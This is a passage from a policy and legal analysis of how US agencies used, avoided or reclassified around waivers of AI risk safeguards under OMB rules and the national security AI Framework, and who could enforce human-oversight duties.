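The board's staff continued to issue reports under rules that the full board had adopted in October 2024 for periods without a quorum. During 2025, the CIA's privacy office answered the board's requests for information, including requests for a review of Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. So someone at the board would probably still have read a Section 803 report that listed a waiver.

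It is less clear what that reader could have done. The statute gives the board access to agency records, including classified ones, if "determined by the Board to be necessary". With a quorum, the board could have decided it needed a Chief AI Officer's waiver log and requested it without waiting for a yearly report. A single member arguably could not have made that decision. Even a full board would have been limited, because its mandate is counterterrorism and the law bars it from access to information about covert action.

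The staff's Section 702 report, issued in April 2026, also led critics to doubt the board's independence. The staff warned that the FBI might miss threats by searching for Americans' information too rarely, an unusual emphasis for a body that had mostly looked for misuse. Kia Hamadanchy of the ACLU told Nextgov that the report came from a single member "hostile to civil liberties concerns". Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, also objected. Both are committed opponents of warrantless surveillance, and the staff could have been right about the FBI. But Congress requires the board's own reports to include minority views, which a one-member board cannot have.

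Losing the quorum mattered more because little could replace the board. In July 2024 the ACLU and Brennan Center told its members that no other body in the executive branch could independently scrutinize national security agencies' AI. They asked the board to compile its own inventory of AI systems used in counterterrorism and publish as much of it as possible. Outsiders could then have compared waiver counts with the inventory. The groups wanted the board to do more and gave little weight to agencies' inspectors general, but their main concern was sound. The other executive branch officials who received waiver reports were the National Security Advisor and the heads of the agencies that had granted the waivers.

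The condition of the agencies' own civil liberties offices is harder to judge. The CIA's office seemed to be working normally in 2025, with a team of privacy officers and a dedicated lawyer. ODNI's office recorded 40 reviews and pieces of advice and 18 oversight reviews in 2024, but those figures predate the new administration. In *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported repeated staff cuts at ODNI under Bill Pulte, its acting director until that summer. It is unclear whether the civil liberties office lost staff, and whether the cuts began before the Framework ended. Under ICD 505, ODNI's civil liberties officer had access to waivers from across the intelligence community, so staff losses in that office would have weakened scrutiny of every intelligence agency's waivers.

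## How waivers work in civilian agencies, where there are public records

Civilian agencies' public records suggest that Chief AI Officers rarely grant waivers. Agencies have removed far more tools from the safeguards by deciding that the tools were not high-impact. These records are the best available evidence of how officials might have used the Framework's waiver power, because national security agencies have published very little about their own waivers and the Framework's waiver clause closely follows OMB's.

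### Three versions of the waiver clause

OMB wrote the first version of the waiver provision for M-24-10 in March 2024. When it replaced that memorandum with M-25-21 in April 2025, it kept, word for word, the sentence that creates the waiver power. M-25-21 now also matters for national security because Trump's June 2026 memorandum calls for national security rules that align with it.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | The Framework (October 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
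|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Higher risks to safety or rights "overall"; unacceptable impediment to critical operations | Higher risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety; unacceptable impediment to critical operations; exceptionally grave damage to national security | Same as M-24-10 |
| Duration | No fixed limit | Up to one year | No fixed limit |
| Renewal | Agency certifies each year that the waiver is still valid | Officer decides each year whether to reauthorize | Officer certifies each year that the waiver is still valid |
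| Delegation | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Reporting deadline | 30 days, to OMB | At once to agency leadership; three days to the department head and National Security Advisor | 30 days, to OMB |
| Public disclosure | Summary and justification of each waiver, where law and policy allow | Yearly count | Same as M-24-10 |
| Human oversight | Identify decisions AI may not make without additional human oversight, intervention and accountability | "Appropriate" human consideration and/or oversight, with clear accountability | Oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable" for the use |

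Neither OMB memorandum sets an end date for civilian waivers. Agencies must certify each waiver annually, but OMB did not specify that a waiver ends if the agency fails to certify it. The Framework was stricter, because its waivers lapsed after a year unless the Chief AI Officer renewed them.

The civilian rules require much more disclosure. Under the *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, agencies had to post a summary of each active waiver and its justification by 3 April 2026. If an agency keeps a tool out of its public inventory, it must still publish how many uses have a waiver and how many practices it has waived for each. Unlike the Framework's count, these figures let a reader tell whether an agency waived one practice or all seven in M-25-21, even without knowing what the tool does.

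Some of these summaries could still contain little detail. Alder (2024) reported for FedScoop that a draft of OMB's reporting instructions for 2024 referred to specific information that waiver disclosures would include, but the final version left those references out.

The Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory, but it must report waivers for AI outside national security systems. Its 2024 compliance plan promised department-wide guidance on requesting them, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*. The Pentagon's Chief AI Officer therefore worked under two sets of waiver rules. A waiver for a hiring tool would have gone to OMB, with a summary on a public website, while one for an intelligence tool would have gone to the National Security Advisor and been counted in a yearly total.

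OMB also loosened the human-oversight practice in its 2025 memo, M-25-21. Agencies no longer have to identify the decisions that AI may not make without additional human oversight. Oversight must be "suitable", which leaves agencies about as much room as the Framework's "appropriate". OMB still requires a fail-safe, but only when practicable and consistent with the agency's existing practices. M-25-21 is stronger than the Framework in one respect, because it requires agencies to give people affected by AI-enabled decisions access to a timely human review "when appropriate".

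### The Chief AI Officer as a champion of adoption

M-24-10 listed 21 duties for a Chief AI Officer, including seven under the heading of managing risks, one of which was granting waivers. In M-25-21, OMB told agencies to identify an officer "to champion their agency's AI goals" and to redefine governance as "an enabler of effective and safe innovation". According to ML Strategies (2025), a government relations firm, the officer's job is to encourage AI use where the risk is lower, reduce the risks where the impact is higher, and advise on the agency's spending.

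M-25-21 mostly changes the emphasis of the Chief AI Officer's role. Officers already had to advocate for AI under M-24-10, and they still have to oversee compliance and set up independent reviews. But an officer whose agency expects them to champion AI will find it harder to refuse a waiver that would get a tool into use.

Two other changes probably matter more, because they made it easier to avoid the safeguards without a waiver. The first is who can decide that a tool OMB presumes to be high-impact, such as many used in law enforcement, does not meet the definition. M-24-10 let only the Chief AI Officer decide this, but M-25-21 lets "an appropriate agency official" do so and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. OMB sees the decision only if it asks. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the official at any time, but has to notice the problem first.

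The second change is an exemption for pilots. An agency can run a pilot without the minimum practices if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable, and people should be able to opt out when possible. For a new tool, certification is much easier to get than a waiver because the officer does not have to find that a safeguard would cause any harm, and OMB set no maximum length for pilots.

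### What agencies did at the 2024 deadline

M-24-10 gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to apply its practices or stop using any AI that did not comply. An agency that needed longer could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year, which OMB would not renew. The agency had to justify the delay, describe how it was limiting the risks in the meantime, and submit a plan for full compliance. On paper, an extension was harder to get than a waiver, which an agency could grant itself.

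The federal Chief Information Officers Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) counted 227 AI uses that could affect rights or safety as of 16 December 2024. OMB had granted extensions for 206 of them, or 91%. Agencies most often wanted more time for independent evaluations, mitigation of emerging risks, and impact assessments. The council's summary gives no total for waivers.

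When deciding on extensions, OMB considered whether taking the AI offline would interrupt critical government processes. This is close to the operations ground for a waiver, so many of these agencies could probably have argued for a waiver instead. It is unclear why they did not. They may have seen an extension as safer because OMB shared responsibility for it and because asking for more time looks better than announcing an exemption.

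OMB rescinded M-24-10 in April 2025, when its practices had barely begun to bind agencies. M-25-21 gave agencies a new deadline of 3 April 2026, 16 months after the old one. A tool with an extension in December 2024 could have run for all 16 months without either the full safeguards or a waiver.

### The 2025 inventories and compliance plans

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, 445 of them high-impact. Veterans Affairs had 215 of the high-impact uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The 2024 figures depend on the date of the count, because late submissions raised the total.

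| | 2024, December count | 2024, later count | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported uses | 1,757 | About 2,130 | 3,611 |
| Uses that needed the safeguards | 227 | 351 | 445 |
| Share of all uses | 13% | 16.5% | 12.3% |

Part of the growth in disclosed AI uses came from better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 and attributed the rise to changes in what it reported, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (2026).

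Waivers hardly appear in these records. Agencies had to publish compliance plans in September 2025, and FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 of them. Most described a process for granting waivers, but none reported approving one. Labor, Veterans Affairs, the Export-Import Bank and the agency that supervises offenders in Washington, D.C. said they had found no use that needed a waiver. The answer from Veterans Affairs is the most significant because it has more high-impact uses than any other agency. The National Archives went further than OMB required and allowed waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to National Law Review.

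Reclassification was far more common than waivers. The 2025 inventory includes 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then determined were not. Such a determination exempts a use from all seven practices, while a waiver exempts it only from the practices the waiver names. The official only has to find that the AI's output is not a principal basis for a significant decision, and does not have to find, as for a waiver, that a safeguard would increase risks or impede operations.

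Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) compared more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 (about 85%) kept a high-impact label in 2025 and 32 lost it. In more than half of the 32 cases, agencies said that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the label, including some in health care billing and diagnosis. Brookings could not match every use because some agencies did not give their tools permanent identifiers.

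The inventories are also unreliable. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 early inventories it analyzed. FedScoop reported that GAO later found the Small Business Administration had not complied with the inventory law until spring 2026, although the agency had used AI since at least 2021. GAO does not seem to have audited waivers themselves. Brookings calculated that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards, so if an agency skipped a practice, a reader might not be able to tell whether it had a waiver.

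### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

M-25-21 does not allow extensions, so by 3 April 2026 an agency had to apply the practices to each high-impact tool, waive them, or stop using the tool. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

The article describes one waiver, in which the Energy Department's Chief AI Officer waived independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department classified the tool as not high-impact, so it probably did not need a waiver.

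Other agencies found different solutions:

- Energy relabeled two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact.
- The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system.
- Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard information for 90 deployed uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment.
- State retired one high-impact use that had been in a pilot.
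- Labor paused or discontinued every use that fell short of the standards.

Some of these decisions look reasonable. Copilot is a general office assistant, and most uses of it don't significantly affect anyone's rights. OMB wanted agencies to retire tools that cannot meet the safeguards. But NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, while its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished, and FedScoop mentions no waiver for it. If NASA was already using the tool, it should have waived the review or stopped using the tool.

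Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that waivers could become more common as agencies refine their approach. This is plausible because agencies had only just reached a deadline they could not postpone.

### Homeland Security and Justice

These two departments use AI for policing, border control and investigations, so their civilian tools most resemble the ones the Framework covered. Neither had posted an updated inventory when FedScoop checked after the deadline.

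In January 2026, Homeland Security's AI inventory listed 51 active high-impact uses and 46 that the department had presumed to be high-impact but determined were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Those 46 are about two-fifths of the 110 such determinations across the government. The department justified most of them by saying that the AI only supported a decision. It updated the inventory in July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the two versions.

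| Tool | Function | Status | Published reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELITE | Extracts information from records, such as warrants, to help immigration officers find people | Determined not high-impact | Output is only address data and not a principal basis for a decision |
| Consular Consolidated Database | Searches visa applicants' data and uses facial recognition to detect fraud | Downgraded by July | Advanced search function, not a principal basis |
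| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | Used by Customs and Border Protection | Downgraded by July | None |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis | Used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) | Moved back to a pilot | None |
| Hurricane Score | Scored noncitizens from one to five on the risk that they would abscond | Retired after seven years | None reported |

The explanation for ELITE is weak because an address can be the main reason officers go to a house, even if it is not the legal basis for arresting the person who lives there. The explanation for the visa database is more persuasive, if officers actually treat a facial recognition match as a lead and check it themselves.

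ICE's license plate tool shows how the pilot exemption can replace a waiver. ICE had listed it as operational since September 2025, with its safeguards still in progress. By July 2026, ICE had relabeled it a pilot and deleted the safeguard entries. If the Chief AI Officer certified the pilot, ICE could lawfully keep using the tool without finishing those safeguards, as long as the pilot stayed within the limits on scale and duration and ICE applied the practices where practicable. A waiver would have required a written finding, a report to OMB and a public justification.

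Customs and Border Protection also removed published information about safeguards when it downgraded its traveler identity tool. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that when Homeland Security decides a system is less risky, "the file gets thinner". By contrast, the Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact and described its safeguards, although it said an appeal process was not applicable.

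The department's best-known high-impact tool, Mobile Fortify, had no waiver on record either. Immigration officers have used the app since May 2025 to check faces and fingerprints against government records. By January 2026, ICE had not finished the impact assessment, set up a fail-safe or established an appeal process. ICE did not yet need a waiver, because M-25-21 gave agencies a year to comply. Officers could therefore use the app for about 11 months before any of the safeguards became compulsory.

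Homeland Security has had trouble classifying its AI uses for some time. A February 2024 GAO report on AI for cybersecurity at the department found that the department did not verify whether its inventory characterized each use correctly. Later that year, however, its Chief AI Officer, Eric Hysen, wrote in *AI at DHS* that the department was exceeding government-wide standards on transparency and accountability.

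The Justice Department gave the high-impact label to 114 of its 315 AI uses, FedScoop reported, more than twice Homeland Security's number. But Brookings found that nine of the 32 downgraded uses were Justice Department law enforcement tools. Some of the 32 helped triage threats at FBI field offices or support investigations. An agency could reasonably argue that an agent, not the software, decides which threats to pursue. If the software puts a real threat at the bottom of the list, though, the agent may never look at it.

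The FBI had 50 AI uses in 2025, up from 19 a year earlier, according to FedScoop (2026). In January 2026, it had not completed the required impact assessment for any of its nine deployed high-impact uses. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reported that other parts of the Justice Department said they had started but not finished their safeguards, and that the department withheld some information from the inventory. If the FBI kept using the nine tools after 3 April without finishing the safeguards, it needed waivers. It is unclear whether it finished them, granted waivers or missed the deadline.

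### Amos Toh's criticism

In a 2024 interview with Federal News Network, Amos Toh called M-24-10 one of the most robust frameworks for government AI, but he thought it had two major loopholes. An agency could waive the safeguards or decide that its AI was not a principal basis for a decision. He was particularly worried that agencies would waive safeguards by citing critical law enforcement needs.

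He seems to have been right about the second loophole but, so far, wrong about how often agencies would use the first. There is one described waiver compared with 110 determinations, a large difference even allowing for poor records. This does not show that the waiver standard is strict, because agencies had easier ways to avoid the safeguards, first through extensions and later through reclassification and pilots. Few officers therefore had to find out how much the operations ground would allow.

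In *AI Insight Forum* (2023), a statement to senators about OMB's draft, Toh's colleague Faiza Patel predicted that agencies would meet the waiver standard too easily and objected that they would not have to report waivers publicly. OMB's final version required agencies to report waivers publicly, and the ACLU welcomed the greater transparency while criticizing the exceptions that remained. Public reporting may have discouraged waivers, because an officer has to defend each one in writing. Agencies are also supposed to publish their reasons for reclassifying tools, but Homeland Security did not always do so.

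Experts who have studied the 2025 inventory share Toh's concern about the "principal basis" test. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called it "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the test makes little technical sense, because high-impact AI usually informs a person who then decides. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would be clearer, but it would also cover a chatbot that summarizes a file for a caseworker, so agencies would have to assess many more tools. It would be better to apply her test to the list of presumed high-impact uses, where a mistake is most likely to hurt someone.

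The test also let Homeland Security use human review as a reason not to apply the rules that would have made that review more reliable, such as operator training and monitoring. The department labeled some tools as not affecting rights because a person reviews their output, according to an analysis in Just Security, which pointed out that people tend to defer to automated results. OMB tried to limit this reasoning in M-25-21 by stating that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. But it kept the "principal basis" test, so agencies can still argue that a tool's output is not the principal basis for a decision because a person reviews it.

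### What does not carry over to classified systems

These numbers do not show how often national security agencies reclassified tools. There is a list of 110 reclassified civilian uses because OMB required civilian agencies to publish an inventory with a category for such decisions. The Framework did not require agencies to record why a use fell outside its definition. An intelligence agency could have reclassified tools at the same rate as Homeland Security, or a much higher one, and nobody outside government could have checked by comparing two years of entries.

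The preference for classification over waivers probably carries over to national security AI use. The Framework used the same "principal basis" test, and an official who could avoid the safeguards without written findings had even less reason to ask for a waiver.

However, waivers could have been more common in national security agencies, because the Framework excluded testing under controlled conditions but had no general exemption for pilots in live operations. If ICE's license plate tool had been part of a national security system and counted as high-impact, ICE could not have avoided the safeguards by calling it a pilot.

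The work is also different. Veterans Affairs can usually move a tool back to pre-deployment while it finishes an assessment, with some delay. A military command may not be able to do that during an operation, and an intelligence agency may have few independent reviewers with the clearance to examine a secret tool. Military and intelligence Chief AI Officers would have had stronger arguments under the operations ground than almost any civilian officer, and no duty to publish those arguments.

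## Who could enforce the human-oversight duty

The President or a department head could have ordered an agency to follow the Framework's human-oversight practice. Congress could have pressured agencies or passed a law, but it would first have had to find out what they were doing. A court almost certainly could not have ordered an agency to follow the practice, whether or not a Chief AI Officer had waived it.

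People who ask whether the human-oversight duty was enforceable may be asking whether a judge could act on an outsider's complaint, whether a superior could give orders, or whether Congress and the public could make an agency change course. Agency staff were bound by it as they would be by a boss's instruction, but most of the policy's critics wanted something closer to a law.

### The footnote on enforceable rights

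A footnote at the start of the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* disclaimed "any right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law or in equity" against the government or its staff. NSM-25 ended with the same disclaimer, and the White House repeated it in NSPM-11. Presidents routinely attach this wording to their directives. The disclaimer left the minimum practices binding on agencies but prevented a person harmed by a breach from suing on the basis of the Framework.

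Courts generally apply such disclaimers as written. A recent example is the D.C. Circuit's *Mark Moyar v. United States Department of Defense* (2024). Moyar, a former official at the US Agency for International Development, had his clearance suspended after the Defense Department accused him of publishing classified information. He sued both agencies for the records behind their decisions. A 1995 executive order required agencies to give such records to people they found ineligible for access to secrets, but it stated that it created no enforceable rights.

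The court held that Moyar could not enforce the executive order. He had tried the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the statute people normally use to challenge agency decisions, and mandamus, a court order that makes an official perform a duty. Both failed because he had no enforceable right. The decision is unpublished, but it applied published rulings going back to 1993. Anyone suing under the Framework would have had a weaker case than Moyar, because the executive order at least included a promise to the individual, while the Framework's human-oversight practice included none to the public.

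The D.C. Circuit left open whether Moyar could enforce the Defense Department's own manual, which gave people a "right" to request the records. It sent the case back because the lower court had not considered that question. Departments were supposed to write their own guidance under NSM-25 by April 2025. If Homeland Security had promised travelers a human review in its guidance, a traveler might have been able to argue that the promise was enforceable. But no department had to promise outsiders anything, and a careful agency lawyer would have copied the footnote into the department's guidance.

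### Whether agencies must follow their own rules

A plaintiff's best answer to the footnote would have been the *Accardi* doctrine, named after a 1954 Supreme Court decision. Accardi faced deportation and alleged that officials had prejudged his case instead of using the independent judgment their regulations required. The Court ruled that an agency must follow its own regulations while they are in force, even where it otherwise has wide discretion. Twenty years later, the Court applied the same principle to an internal Bureau of Indian Affairs manual.

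In 2018 a federal judge in Washington used the doctrine against Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The agency's directive required officers to decide case by case whether to release asylum seekers from detention. Over eight months in 2017, three field offices denied every request, and two others denied 92% and 98%. The directive had a disclaimer almost identical to the Framework's, but the judge ordered the agency to comply with the directive. He reasoned that it was partly meant to protect asylum seekers, and the government's lawyers had conceded at the hearing that it was binding.

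That ruling would have been hard to extend to the Framework. It was a trial judge's preliminary decision about a directive that gave each person specific procedures, including an interview and an explanation of any denial. A judge applying the Framework would have had to decide what "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" required. An agency with a waiver would also have been following its own rules, which allowed waivers, so the plaintiff could have argued only that the officer had skipped a step, such as the written determination.

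The doctrine has limits even without a disclaimer. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered secret recordings of a taxpayer bribing the agent who was auditing him. The IRS manual required Justice Department approval for such recordings except in emergencies, and the lower courts had found that the government's own poor scheduling caused the emergency. The Court allowed the recordings as evidence because neither the Constitution nor any statute required the approval rule, and the taxpayer had not relied on it.

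The Court also worried that if judges excluded evidence after every breach, agencies might write fewer protective rules, or write them "in a mere precatory form", meaning as requests. It thought the public was better off with firm internal rules that officials occasionally broke. This is a reasonable defense of disclaimers in general, but it fits the Framework poorly because the drafters ruled out enforcement and still left much of the wording soft.

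*Caceres* did not rule out every suit. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Caceres, a taxpayer, wanted to exclude evidence from a criminal trial, and that some of its most important decisions holding agencies to their rules had begun as APA cases. A person asking a court to set aside an agency's decision would have been in a somewhat better position than Caceres, but would still have had to overcome the footnote.

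### Standing, secrecy and discretion

Most people harmed by a national security AI system would have failed to establish standing before a federal court considered these arguments. Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court held that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups lacked standing to challenge a surveillance law because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or certainly would.

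An advocacy group that objected to a waiver on principle would probably have failed too. In 2018 a federal judge considered a challenge by two advocacy groups and a union to President Trump's order that agencies repeal two regulations for each new one. The challengers argued that they now had to weigh the loss of two existing regulations before proposing any new one. The judge found that merely having to consider this was not enough of an injury to let them sue.

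The passenger in the invented airport example has a real injury, because an officer questioned the passenger for three hours over a false flag. But nobody has to tell the passenger that software produced the flag. Faiza Patel and Patrick Toomey's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* (Just Security, April 2024) explains that notice gives people the information they need to challenge a biased or inaccurate decision in court, and that notice is the exception in national security.

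Even people who know they are on a list may not learn why. The ACLU and Brennan Center gave the example of the No Fly List, where the government may confirm to Americans that they are listed but can withhold its reasons and evidence, including any part AI played. For other watchlists, it refuses even to confirm that someone is listed. In a lawsuit, the government can also object to disclosing classified evidence that the plaintiff may need to prove the case.

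The APA also excludes decisions "committed to agency discretion by law" from judicial review. The leading national security case is *Webster v. Doe*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1988. The CIA had dismissed an employee under a statute that let its director fire anyone when he considered it advisable in the national interest. The Court held that judges could not review the dismissal under the APA, because the statute gave them no meaningful standard to apply.

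The Framework's waiver clause was less open-ended than that statute. A judge could at least have checked whether a written determination and a risk assessment existed. But courts tend to defer to the agency on judgments such as whether a safeguard was an "unacceptable impediment" to operations, particularly in military and intelligence matters.

A plaintiff also could not have used the APA to challenge the President's policy itself. *Reviewing Presidential Orders*, a law review article, explains that the act covers agencies and not the President, and that the few precedents on presidential orders give courts no coherent method for reviewing such orders. A plaintiff could realistically have challenged only what an agency did with a particular tool.

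### What courts could still enforce

A Chief AI Officer could waive only the minimum practices, so the Constitution and Acts of Congress still applied to a tool with a waiver. In *Webster v. Doe*, the U.S. Supreme Court let the dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims even though it had blocked review under the APA. In NSPM-11, the White House referred to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". EPIC responded that constitutional rights also protect noncitizens who count as US persons, and that the executive branch has no authority to ignore those rights when it uses AI.

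Some of the Framework's prohibitions largely restated existing law. For example, agencies could not use AI to unlawfully suppress free speech or to unlawfully disadvantage people because of race or religion. A victim could have sued over the underlying violation without mentioning the Framework.

Human oversight mostly lacked this kind of support. A judge could hear constitutional claims about a watchlist or a detention, but would not be enforcing the Framework in either case. The Fifth Amendment requires fair procedures before the government deprives someone of liberty or property, and a judge might find that a watchlist run entirely by software falls short. The remedy would be a fairer procedure, but not necessarily one in which a person checks every entry. The airport passenger could argue that three hours of questioning was an unreasonable detention, although courts give officers more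 latitude at the border.

A waiver therefore took very little away from people outside the government. The passenger could not have sued over the lack of an analyst's check, whether the agency had waived the check or skipped it.

### Enforcement by superiors

The waiver mattered far more inside the executive branch. In *Internal Administrative Law*, Metzger and Stack (2017) use the title phrase for the directives, guidance and structures that agencies use to control their employees' discretion and presidents use to control the executive branch. They regard this internal law as critical to holding officials accountable. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, a note in the Yale Law Journal, similarly argues that supervisors can use guidance to manage staff only if it is binding to some extent.

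The human-oversight practice was binding in that a program manager who ran a high-impact tool with neither human oversight nor a waiver was disobeying White House policy. The agency could discipline the manager or shut down the tool, but only if a superior knew about the breach and objected to it.

The President could have ordered an agency to comply, had a waiver revoked, or dismissed the officials responsible. Below the President, the Deputies Committee of the National Security Council could have amended the Framework, for example by requiring a second signature on waivers of human oversight. There is no public evidence that it changed the clause.

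The National Security Advisor is a White House adviser and does not command the departments. An Advisor who received a badly argued waiver could have asked the department head to reconsider, raised it with the President, or put it before a council committee. NSM-25 also required departments to send the Advisor their AI guidance before issuing it, and required the Advisor to hold at least one meeting a year to make the departments' policies more consistent. These requirements gave the Advisor a good view of which agencies were deviating, but no independent power to correct them.

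An agency that waived human oversight had to explain itself to the White House within three days. A breach with no waiver was harder to detect, and the agency might never have had to explain it. The Framework suggested that oversight officials report misuse to agency leadership, the Chief AI Officer and, where relevant, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. They would tell the National Security Advisor only "as appropriate", with no deadline.

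| Who might act | Response to a badly justified waiver | Response to a breach with no waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Court | None under the Framework; could enforce other law | The same |
| President | Order the agency to end the waiver, or change the policy | Order the agency to comply |
| National Security Advisor | Question the waiver after receiving the notice | Raise the breach, if someone reported it |
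| Department head | Stop the use of the tool or press the officer to revoke the waiver | Stop the use of the tool and discipline staff |
| Inspector general | Investigate and recommend changes | Investigate, report a violation and recommend changes |
| Employee | Report a concern about harm | Report a concern about harm and a broken rule |
| Congress | Ask questions after the yearly report | Ask questions, if it found out |

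### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Inspectors general, who audit and investigate agencies from within, had the best chance of finding an unreported breach. The Framework did not name them, but it left existing oversight powers in place. An inspector general can examine documents, interview staff and report to Congress, but cannot revoke a waiver or order an agency to switch off a tool.

Inspectors also need a clear rule to measure conduct against. An inspector could easily have reported a violation if operators had received no training and there was no waiver. Reporting one would have been much harder if a supervisor checked 20 watchlist entries a month and the agency considered that "appropriate". The inspector could have called the arrangement unwise, but the agency could have replied that it was following the Framework.

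Inspectors general's past work on intelligence AI did little to inform the public. The inspectors general of the Defense Department and the NSA announced a joint evaluation of the NSA's use of AI in August 2021. More than two years later, in his submission to a Senate forum, *Statement of Patrick Toomey*, Toomey (2023) was still asking the government to release a declassified version of the results. The evaluation may well have led to changes inside the NSA, but outsiders could not tell.

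Inspectors general also depend on the President for their jobs. Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025, including those at Defense and State, three months before agencies had to start following the minimum practices. Their offices kept working, but an acting inspector general has less job security when challenging a program that the department's leadership wants.

Employees could also have raised concerns through the whistleblower procedures that the Framework told agencies to update. The Framework suggested that oversight officials keep their work confidential so that staff could speak without fear of reprisal, but it made an exception for "significant misconduct", including violations of law. The exception was probably meant to stop officials from concealing serious wrongdoing, but an employee could reasonably have worried that reporting a serious problem would bring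 less protection than reporting a minor one.

Federal law also lets intelligence employees take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees. Urgent concerns include serious abuses and violations of law or executive orders, but not differences of opinion about public policy. An employee who reported that a watchlisting tool had no human oversight and no waiver would have had a decent claim to use this route. If the employee had instead objected to the reasons for a waiver, the agency could more easily have dismissed the complaint as a policy disagreement.

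The waiver's most important legal effect was probably to turn something an employee could report as a violation into a decision that a senior official had authorized. In Just Security's collection, Brianna Rosen welcomed NSM-25's attention to whistleblowers but thought it was hardly a substitute for proper oversight. She wanted a mandatory external board.

### Scrutiny from Congress and the public

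Congress can cut a program's funding, call officials to testify or turn a policy into law. Ashley Deeks worried that Congress would not know enough to do so. In the same Just Security collection, she pointed out that NSM-25 required several reports to the National Security Advisor or the President but none to Congress. She called national security AI a "double black box" because the algorithms are opaque and the agencies use them in secret operations. In her view, secrecy makes it especially important for officials to justify their decisions to people at some distance from the work.

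Deeks wrote about NSM-25 and treated the Framework as still to be developed. The Framework partly addressed her point about reporting by requiring privacy officers to include every waiver in a yearly report that goes to Congress. It did not adopt her proposal for interagency review of high-impact operations, or her proposed high bar for waiving that review. In earlier work, she had argued that Congress should regulate high-risk national security AI by statute, with interagency review run by the executive branch as the fallback.

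Interagency review would have had officials outside the agency that wanted a waiver review it. The State Department, for example, might have objected to a Pentagon tool that could kill an ally's citizens, and the Justice Department to one that watched Americans. The main drawback is that a White House committee would not have had time to examine every high-impact system closely each year.

A narrower version would have been more practical. The committee could have reviewed only waivers of human oversight, and only for tools that inform military strikes, detention or watchlisting. In an emergency, an agency could have started using the tool at once and faced the review afterwards. The reviewers would still have been the President's own officials, so they would have done little to restrain an agency that had the President's support.

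Faiza Patel had access to the Framework when she wrote for the Just Security collection but had not yet studied its safeguards in detail. She objected mainly that the work would take place "almost entirely behind closed doors". The public did not know which programs came under the Framework and which under OMB's civilian rules. A civil liberties group might therefore have been unable to tell which safeguards a tool was supposed to have, let alone whether the agency had waived them.

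Patel saw some promise in the yearly reports on waivers but planned to wait and see how much they revealed. Similar reports had often been "sanitized", perhaps because agency leaders vetted them, and she feared that agencies would interpret the protection of sources and methods too broadly. The CIA's report for 2025 doesn't mention waivers, which is consistent with her concern, though the agency may have had none to report.

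Toomey objected that neither NSM-25 nor the Framework mentioned the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. He was right about the wording, but privacy officers would still have reported waivers to the board. His objection to the lack of notice and redress was stronger, because the people with the strongest grounds for complaint would often not have known about them.

### Proposals for an outside overseer

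Patel and Toomey proposed in an April 2024 Just Security article, six months before NSM-25, that Congress either expand the Oversight Board or create a new body with authority over all AI in national security systems. The board's counterterrorism mandate could leave out, for example, AI used in counterintelligence or against protesters under the pretext of protecting federal monuments.

Their overseer would have had:

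- full-time members, including experts in computer science and machine learning
- access to training data, test results and the models themselves
- an official in each agency who had to notify it of existing and planned AI systems
- a duty to seek declassification of its reports
- express authority to recommend that an agency stop using a system whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks

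The board would have needed much more money for this. In 2023 it had a budget of $12.3 million and 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist. The inspector general at Homeland Security had $214.9 million to oversee a single department, though on a much wider range of subjects. By the time of the article, the board had issued eight public reports on counterterrorism programs and four follow-up assessments since its creation in 2007.

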